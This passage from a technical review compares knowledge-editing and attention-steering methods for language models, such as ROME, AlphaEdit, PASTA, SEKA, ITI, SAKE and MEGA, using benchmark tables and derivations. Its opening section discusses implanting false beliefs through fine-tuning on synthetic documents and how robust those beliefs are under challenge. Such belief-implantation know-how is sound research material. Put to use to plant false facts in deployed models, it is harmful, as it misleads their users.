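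The methods differed more when the models were challenged on the false fact. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation. Models trained on documents mostly kept the implanted belief and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Prompted models often abandoned it, and AlphaEdit's edits also failed.

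The exceptions were mostly facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of such facts could still be distinguished from those of true ones. Facts about events after the training data ended are weak evidence that the training works, because the unedited model already treated many of the false versions as plausible.

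These results are strong evidence against the claim that an edit fails because it applies the same weights to every input. The fixed weight change from training on synthetic documents worked across tasks, instructions and conversations very different from the training text. Prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and works only through attention to the prompt, was less robust.

### Breadth and training text

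Training on synthetic documents uses more text than AlphaEdit and can change more of the model, so the comparison doesn't show whether AlphaEdit's edits are too local or trained on too little text. The comparison may also put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it was designed for separate subject–relation–object triples rather than a connected story. LoRA can add matrices to attention as well as to MLPs, so part of the benefit might come from changes to attention parameters.

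Other results suggest that the training text matters a great deal. Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned models on paraphrases of the same description instead of varied documents, and concluded that the variety of the documents was a key reason why the beliefs generalised. Both approaches used fine-tuning, so the difference can't come from AlphaEdit being confined to a few layers. Pan and colleagues' LoRA results also suggest that the text matters. LoRA makes a broader change than FiNE, but when trained on a single fact in LLaMA-3, it left only 17.5% of the subject's other properties unchanged. The figure was 73.5% in LLaMA-2, so broad changes with little text aren't always this damaging, but breadth alone doesn't make an edit precise.

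Varied text isn't enough to keep a broad edit specific either. Without the ordinary web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document, the trained models brought up the false fact when answering unrelated questions. The web pages presumably teach the model when the fact is irrelevant, which is roughly what specificity prompts test. Training a single MLP layer on the same 80,000 documents would help show how much a broader edit adds. If the resulting belief were as deep as with LoRA, confining the edit to one layer would not be the problem.

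A follow-up study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained a model on synthetic documents while the fact behind each document appeared in a marked block of the system prompt, so that the model would learn to treat whatever was in that block as true. This worked better than prompting an untrained model. But beliefs that relied on the prompt were again weaker than those put into the weights by ordinary synthetic-document training, giving way more easily in long arguments. However, the prompted version used far fewer training documents per fact, 200 to 500 compared with 10,000 for the ordinary one.

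## Trials of attention-level interventions

If attention often causes edits to fail, changing attention might work better than changing MLP neurons. Researchers have tried this by editing attention's learned parameters, by altering attention weights while the model runs, and by adding vectors to the output of attention heads. Editing the parameters is still a fixed edit. Altering the attention weights changes how much a head reads from each token, but not the information available at that token. Adding vectors to a head's output can introduce new information, but doesn't change that head's attention weights.

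### Editing attention parameters

Early comparisons favoured MLP edits over attention edits. MEND, which uses a trained network to predict weight changes, normally edits MLPs. In 2021 its developers also applied it to the attention query, key, value and output matrices in the same blocks. GPT-Neo and GPT-J had to learn a ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage, while Google's T5 models had to learn answers to questions. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded.

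| Model | MLP edited | Attention edited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 81 | 73 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 88 | 54 |
| T5-XL, 2.8 billion | 88 | 63 |
| T5-XXL, 11 billion | 89 | 78 |

In GPT-J, the attention edits also raised perplexity on other text four times as much as the MLP edits did. The developers suggest that MLP edits may work better simply because MLPs hold most of a model's parameters. In GPT-J, the two MLP matrices in a block have twice as many weights as the four attention matrices, so the comparison doesn't show that an MLP weight is a better target than an attention weight.

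Meng and colleagues compared an attention edit with ROME in GPT-2 XL. For the attention edit, they fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33, close to where attention had its largest effect in causal tracing, and kept each weight within 0.001 of its original value. After being edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, both models completed the original prompt with "Rome". Given a question about what the Eiffel Tower is, the attention-edited model generated text that described it as a symbol of France and mentioned Paris, whereas the ROME-edited model's text described it as the symbol of Rome.

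This test changed both the editing method and the location. Fine-tuning with a similar cap also generalises poorly when it edits an MLP layer. In GPT-2 Large, a smaller model, it passed 63.0% of paraphrase tests, compared with 96.3% for ROME. Some of ROME's advantage over the attention edit therefore probably comes from how it computes the change.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that attention parameters are a safer place for an edit. Suppose an edit adds a rank-one change to a head's combined value and output matrix, so that the head writes a new vector $d$ whenever the source token matches a pattern $u$. At position $i$ the change adds

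$$\sum_p \alpha_{i,p}\,(u\cdot x_p)\,d$$

where $\alpha_{i,p}$ is the attention weight on position $p$ and $x_p$ is the vector the head reads there. If another context lowers the attention to the subject from 73% to 27%, the edit loses nearly two thirds of its effect. An edit to an MLP at the subject also depends on later heads to carry its output, but many heads in several layers can do this.

### Reweighting attention to the prompt

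A different approach leaves all parameters unchanged and makes the model pay more attention to part of the prompt. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced the best-known method, PASTA. A user marks some text, such as an instruction or a new fact. While the model runs, PASTA changes the attention weights $A_{ij}$ in selected heads to

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases}\beta A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked}\\ A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

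with $\beta$ greater than 1 and $C_i$ chosen so that the weights still sum to one. As *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, PASTA reduces the weights on everything that isn't marked, which gives the same result after normalisation.

For example, if a head gives the marked text 20% of its attention and $\beta$ is 10, the new share is $2/(2+0.8)$, or 71%. Adding $\ln 10$, about 2.3, to the marked tokens' scores before the softmax has the same effect. In the original tests, PASTA improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy by an average of 22% over prompting with a few examples, across four tasks that included long contexts and conflicts between facts.

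A constant factor can overcorrect when a head already attends to the marked text. SpotLight, the method from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), instead measures the attention and intervenes only when it is too low. If the marked text has a share $p$ and the target is $t$, the required addition to its scores is

$$b=\ln\frac{t\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-t)}$$

SpotLight raises the share of attention each head gives to a chosen text until it reaches a target. If the target is 30%, a head that gives the text 10% needs 1.35 added to its attention scores for that text before the softmax, and a head that already gives it 40% needs no change. SpotLight applies this to all heads, so it doesn't require a search for the right ones. It improved instruction following in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

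SEKA, the method in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), changes the attention keys of marked tokens before the model computes its attention weights. The main aim is speed, because PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which the fastest implementations of attention never store. In one of the paper's tests, PASTA increased the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds, while SEKA added 0.03 seconds.

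SEKA first compares the keys of the same passage when it is relevant to a question and when it isn't. From these it derives a projection matrix $P$, which keeps only the part of a key that lies in directions associated with relevance. In simplified form, each marked token's key then becomes

$$k' = k + g\,Pk$$

where $g$ sets the strength. The full method combines two such projections and uses only heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and irrelevant passages.

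SEKA can raise or lower a marked token's attention score depending on the query, whereas PASTA raises attention to marked tokens regardless of the query. Suppose $P$ keeps only the first coordinate, $g$ is 0.5 and a marked token has the key $(4,2)$. The new key is $(6,2)$. For a query of $(1,1)$, the score rises from 6 to 8, but for a query of $(-1,1)$, it falls from −2 to −4.

Li and colleagues tested both methods on CounterFact, but with the new fact in the prompt. Each prompt stated the old fact as previously true and the new one as currently true, then asked the question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the new fact won in current open models from Alibaba (Qwen3) and Google (Gemma 3).

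| Model | No steering | New fact between asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | SEKA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |

Without steering, the models followed the current fact only about half the time or less, even though the prompt stated it. Reweighting attention to the sentence stating that fact nearly always fixed this, which is strong evidence that attention can determine which of two answers in the prompt a model gives. The particular directions matter less than Li and colleagues' explanation might suggest. With random directions, SEKA still beat PASTA in three of the five models, so much of the gain seems to come from enlarging the marked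 keys.

### A fact the prompt doesn't contain

In this test, someone has already found the right fact, put it in the prompt and marked it. Reweighting attention corrects a model's underuse of the prompt but cannot supply a missing fact. For example, if an unedited model receives only "The Eiffel Tower is located in", more attention to "Eiffel Tower" will give more weight to a vector that favours "Paris".

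Reweighting attention might help after a weight edit. In the theory section's third example, the edit had 64% strength and the subject received 27% of the attention. The resulting push of 1.7 toward "Rome" was too small to overcome the lead of 3 that "Paris" had. Raising the subject's share of attention to 50% would increase the push to 3.2, just enough for "Rome" to win. But if the edit has almost no strength in that context, no attention weight can make it work. More attention to an edited subject can also cause the model to give the new answer to other questions. SADR's penalty on attention drift is meant to prevent this.

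Even for text in the prompt, a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the value the head copies from it, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out in its study of conflicts between system and user instructions. Suppose a head reads only two texts. Per unit of attention, the marked text adds 1 point to its answer, while a rival text adds 5 points to the opposite answer. The marked text then needs 83% of the head's attention for the two answers to tie.

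The benefit also depends on marking the right text. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. Models usually miss answers in the middle of such a list. Marking the middle passages largely corrected this problem, but marking all 30 slightly worsened it in some cases. PASTA generally did worse than no steering. It also reduced Gemma3-12B's score from 93.9 to 68.5 on a task that required rewriting pronouns, so forcing attention onto one part of a prompt can damage how the model handles the rest.

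Li and colleagues report no CounterFact score that measures whether the marked fact affects unrelated questions. This is worth testing because Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that merely mentioning an edited fact could make models repeat the new answer where it didn't belong. Steering attention towards the marked fact could make the problem worse.

### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI), a method from 2023, steers the output of attention heads instead of their attention weights. Its purpose is to make a model more truthful in general rather than to change one fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reproduced it with Alpaca-7B and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. The procedure has five steps:

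1. Give the model questions with true and false answers, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each of the 1,024 heads, train a simple classifier to tell from its output whether the answer was true.
3. Select the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers.
4. In each selected head, find the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers, and scale it by how much the outputs normally vary in that direction.
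5. Add a multiple of this vector to the head's output each time the model generates a token.

If $\theta_h$ is the vector for head $h$ and $W_h$ is the matrix that converts the head's output for the residual stream, the layer's output changes by

$$\gamma\sum_h W_h\,\theta_h$$

where $\gamma$ is the chosen strength. Nothing in this expression depends on the prompt. The intervention is equivalent to adding a constant to the layer's bias, so it is as fixed as an edit to a neuron's output vector, and arguably more so, since a neuron's contribution at least varies with its activation. ITI is therefore not an example of an intervention that adapts to the context.

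In the reproduction, steering the 16 heads ITI selected worked much better than steering 16 random ones. ITI's success seemed to show that a few heads encode truthfulness, but ITI uses the same recordings to select heads and to compute the vectors it adds to them. A head with an inaccurate classifier will probably also get a poor vector, and steering it will then fail even if a better vector would have worked.

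To separate the two, the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Let $o$ be the outputs of all heads in a layer, joined into one vector. They added a rank-one change to the layer's output matrix, which alters its output by

$$(a\cdot o)\sum_h W_h\,b_h$$

and trained $a$ and $b$ to make true answers more likely than false ones. Setting $b_h$ to zero for every other head restricts where the edit writes. The form resembles ROME's, with a fixed vector whose strength is a dot product with the current activations.

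With this training, editing the selected heads worked about as well as editing all heads, on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. However, editing random sets of 16 heads often worked equally well. The researchers then edited 24 heads one at a time and found five that were as effective, none of which had an accurate classifier. The success of editing the selected heads is therefore not evidence that truthfulness is located there. Hase and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about MLP layers and facts.

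The single-head result is slightly less surprising than it sounds. Training restricted $b$ to one head but left $a$ unrestricted, so the strength of the edit could still depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The result therefore shows that editing one head's output is enough, but not that information from one head is enough. It still counts against the original claim, because edits to the heads that ITI selected could also use information from all the heads in the layer.

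These results also weaken the earlier conclusion about attention parameters. The trained edits, which are fixed rank-one changes to attention output matrices, improved answers to questions outside the training set. However, as with the refusal edits by Eswar and colleagues, the model could presumably already produce the desired behaviour.

### Steering behind a detector

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, adapted steering to individual facts. They argue that weight edits generalise poorly because they are fitted to a single prompt. For each edit, SAKE collects about 100 paraphrases of the prompt, generated by another language model, and sometimes prompts about consequences of the fact. It records the last layer's state at the last token of each prompt twice, once with the prompt alone and once with the prompt preceded by an instruction to avoid the old answer and repeat a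 sentence containing the new one. The second set of recordings shows what the state looks like when the model is about to give the new answer.

SAKE then computes a map from the first set of states to the second. With means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$, the map is

$$m(h)=\mu_t+A\,(h-\mu_s)$$

where $A$ is the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues for which $A\,\Sigma_s A=\Sigma_t$, so that the mapped states have the mean and covariance of the second set.

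If both sets follow normal distributions, this map moves one onto the other with the smallest total squared distance. In one dimension, $A$ is the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one. Suppose the old states have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new ones have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Then $A=3$, so a state of 3, which is 1 above the old mean, becomes 13, 3 above the new mean. Adding only the difference between the means would give 11.

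Applying this map to every prompt would ruin unrelated answers, so a scope detector gates the intervention. It compares a vector representing the whole prompt with the average for the edit's paraphrases, and SAKE applies the map only if the distance between them is below a threshold. SAKE resists misleading context without correcting attention, because it acts after the last attention layer has run, when no head can restore the old answer within the same step.

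On 2,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, SAKE passed 84.9% of paraphrase tests and ROME passed 73.7%. A method that used the same detector as SAKE but added only the difference between the means passed 35.5%, so the detector alone can't explain SAKE's success on paraphrases. The detector does largely determine specificity, as Scialanga and colleagues acknowledge.

They also gave MEMIT ten consequences of each fact as additional edits, to see whether more varied prompts would help a weight edit. This version did worse than ROME on tests of the consequences in both models. This may be because many of the extra prompts concern the same subject, and so have similar edit keys, yet require different answers. A method that assigns one value to each key would have to compromise between those answers. If that is the reason, the result may not count against fitting edits to more text.

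### MEGA and the attribution behind it

*The Anatomy of an Edit* tries to use the workings of successful edits to decide where to steer. Its researchers, Cao and colleagues, first examined GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B after edits with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact and 16 worked examples in the prompt. For each method, they analysed about 50 successful and 50 failed edits. They measured how much a layer's attention or MLP output $c$ raises the log-probability of an answer $y$ when added to the residual stream $h$ at the last token:

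$$C(y)=\log p(y\mid h+c)-\log p(y\mid h)$$

The effect of an edit is an attention output's contribution to a token's log probability in the edited model minus its contribution in the unedited model. For example, if an attention output raises the probability of "Rome" from 10% to 11% before the edit and from 10% to 15% after it, the effect is $\ln 1.5-\ln 1.1$, or about 0.31.

In both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2, middle and late attention layers accounted for most of the shift towards the new answer. Attention and MLPs in middle layers together suppressed the old answer. The MLPs promoted the new answer modestly in LLaMA2 and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL.

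Holmov and colleagues found a similar rise in attention's contributions, but the same objection applies. After a ROME or MEMIT edit at the subject, only attention can carry the new answer to the last token. In-context editing also needs attention to carry the new fact from earlier in the prompt. Attention's contributions would therefore rise even if attention were a poor place to make an edit.

The team's method, MEGA, combines this analysis with SAKE's map and detector. It records states at the last token, reduces them to the 512 directions in which they vary most, and learns a map between the old and new versions. While the model runs, MEGA changes the attention outputs in a range of middle and late layers so that the residual stream just after attention moves to the mapped state. For CounterFact, these are layers 15 to 40 in GPT-2 XL and 13 to 31 in LLaMA2. The table gives the percentage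 of tests passed on 120 CounterFact edits. One doubt prompt questions the new answer, and the other asserts the old one.

| | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | Answer questioned | Old answer asserted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 100 | 80 | 86 | 36 | 7 | 62 |
| SAKE, GPT-2 XL | 99 | 85 | 83 | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| MEGA, GPT-2 XL | 99 | 93 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| ROME, LLaMA2 | 100 | 81 | 91 | 3 | 41 | 63 |
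| SAKE, LLaMA2 | 98 | 83 | 84 | 92 | 96 | 91 |
| MEGA, LLaMA2 | 99 | 91 | 89 | 100 | 97 | 95 |

MEGA averages 96 overall and ROME 62, but more than 90% of the difference comes from the two doubt tests. On the three standard measures alone, MEGA averages 93 and ROME 89 in GPT-2 XL. The doubt tests measure something important, and ROME fails them badly, but SAKE does almost as well as MEGA without intervening in any attention layer.

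MEGA's lead over SAKE is small for a test of 120 edits, where a score of 90% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The researchers also report the best of many combinations of layers and components. They appear to have chosen it using the same 120 edits, which would inflate MEGA's scores by an unknown amount. Both models were already old when the researchers tested them.

### Gate, location or attention

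Comparisons within MEGA provide a better test of attention's role, because every version uses the same detector. These are the averages over the five CounterFact measures, with 512 directions:

| What MEGA steers | GPT-2 XL, layers 15–40 | LLaMA2, layers 13–31 | LLaMA2, layers 15–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after attention | 95.8 | 95.2 | 93.0 |
| Residual stream after the whole block | 94.6 | 84.4 | 95.2 |
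| Attention output alone | 89.8 | 90.4 | 85.3 |
| MLP output alone | 28.9 | 31.6 | 40.4 |

Steering the residual stream after the whole block works about as well as steering it after attention, if done in suitable layers. The best LLaMA2 averages for the two are the same. Steering only the attention output does slightly worse in all three columns. Whether the change reaches the last token's residual stream in the right layers seems to matter more than whether it passes through attention.

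Steering MLP outputs hardly worked, but this doesn't show that MLPs are unsuitable for edits. MEGA steers them at the last token, towards the outputs they produce when the model gives the new answer. If MLPs there contribute little to the answer, imitating their outputs will have little effect. ROME instead changes an MLP at the subject, and it succeeds on the prompt used for the edit in every case in the CounterFact table.

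The detector's influence is clearest in the specificity scores. In LLaMA2, specificity was 88.8% in all of these settings, including one in which MLP steering installed no new answers. The simplest explanation is that the detector wrongly admitted about 11% of the unrelated prompts, and any steering changed the answers to those. In GPT-2 XL, most of the successful settings had a specificity of about 87%.

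The MEND paper tested a detector that replaces the edit. It stores the model's internal state for an edited question along with the new answer, and returns that answer if a later question produces a sufficiently similar state. On short questions, this method succeeded more than 99% of the time, slightly more often than MEND. Halving the distance threshold reduced success to 70%, and doubling it reduced accuracy on unrelated questions by 22 points. With long Wikipedia passages, the method succeeded in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 86% for MEND. A gated method's high scores on CounterFact's short prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how it performs in longer contexts.

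A useful experiment would apply ROME's edit only when MEGA's detector accepts the prompt. The detector alone wouldn't help with doubt prompts, because ROME's edit is already active there, but it would allow a stronger edit without affecting the prompts it rejects. If the model then kept the edited answer on doubt prompts, much of MEGA's advantage would come from gating the edit. If it still reverted to the original answer, acting near the end of the prompt would look more important.

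MEGA did much worse on facts about popular subjects from the RippleEdits dataset. One edit changes the musician Prince's sibling. The test questions then cover the new sibling's profession, the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince), the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson", and Prince's mother, whose identity should not change. The percentages again come from 120 edits.

| | Efficacy | Fact about the new sibling | Prince described indirectly | Prince's full name | Prince's mother | Average |
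|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 96 | 22 | 0 | 53 | 27 | 40 |
| SAKE, GPT-2 XL | 45 | 60 | 35 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
| MEGA, GPT-2 XL | 80 | 28 | 45 | 64 | 32 | 50 |
| ROME, LLaMA2 | 99 | 20 | 4 | 73 | 53 | 50 |
| SAKE, LLaMA2 | 47 | 13 | 24 | 63 | 48 | 39 |
| MEGA, LLaMA2 | 82 | 7 | 25 | 64 | 33 | 42 |

In LLaMA2, MEGA scores lower than ROME on average and fails on 18% of the prompts used to make the edits. MEGA does better when the question describes the subject indirectly, where ROME almost always fails. ROME's edit responds to the key for "Prince", which never appears in such a question, whereas MEGA can act on the final answer. MEGA's low score on unrelated questions about the same subject is consistent with a problem in its detector. Questions about Prince's sibling and his mother are nearly identical as text, so a simple distance measure may not separate them.

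However, the averages for this dataset deserve little weight and can't establish which method is better. In one GPT-2 XL setting, steering MLP outputs succeeded on only 1.7% of edits but scored 100% on other names for the subject. Some scores presumably cover only a few eligible cases, so methods with different success rates may have been scored on different cases. The results are also sensitive to the set-up. Scialanga and colleagues had reported much better results for SAKE in LLaMA2, with 44% instead of 13% on facts about the new object, using the full dataset, more prompts about consequences and a slightly different threshold.

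### Whether heads keep their roles

Chen and colleagues found that the neurons that matter for a fact often change with the wording. Attention heads might be better targets if they kept their roles, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Li and colleagues compared attention keys for the same text when a question made it relevant and when it didn't. In four sizes of Qwen3, the differences were largest in middle and late layers. They cite earlier research which found that retrieval heads, a small set of heads that find relevant information in a prompt, stay the same after fine-tuning, but that the context determines when they become active.

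A head can therefore perform the same function across contexts but affect the answer differently. Unlike a neuron, whose output vector is fixed, a retrieval head writes information that depends on the tokens it attends to. It can support the new answer when it attends to "Rome" in the prompt, but may bring out the stored answer, "Paris", when it attends to "Eiffel Tower" in an unedited model. Strengthening the head would then help a new fact in one context and hurt it in another, and switching it off could impair both memory and the use of the prompt.

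The choice of heads also matters more for some tasks than for others. When Li and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with random directions, it scored 88.7 on the pronoun task if they steered only the selected heads and 37.0 if they steered all heads. On CounterFact prompts with Qwen3-14B, however, steering all heads instead of only the selected ones raised success from 86.3% to 95.3%. Neither comparison tests whether the same heads matter for different wordings of one fact. To test that, researchers would have to repeat Chen and colleagues' ablation test with heads instead of neurons.
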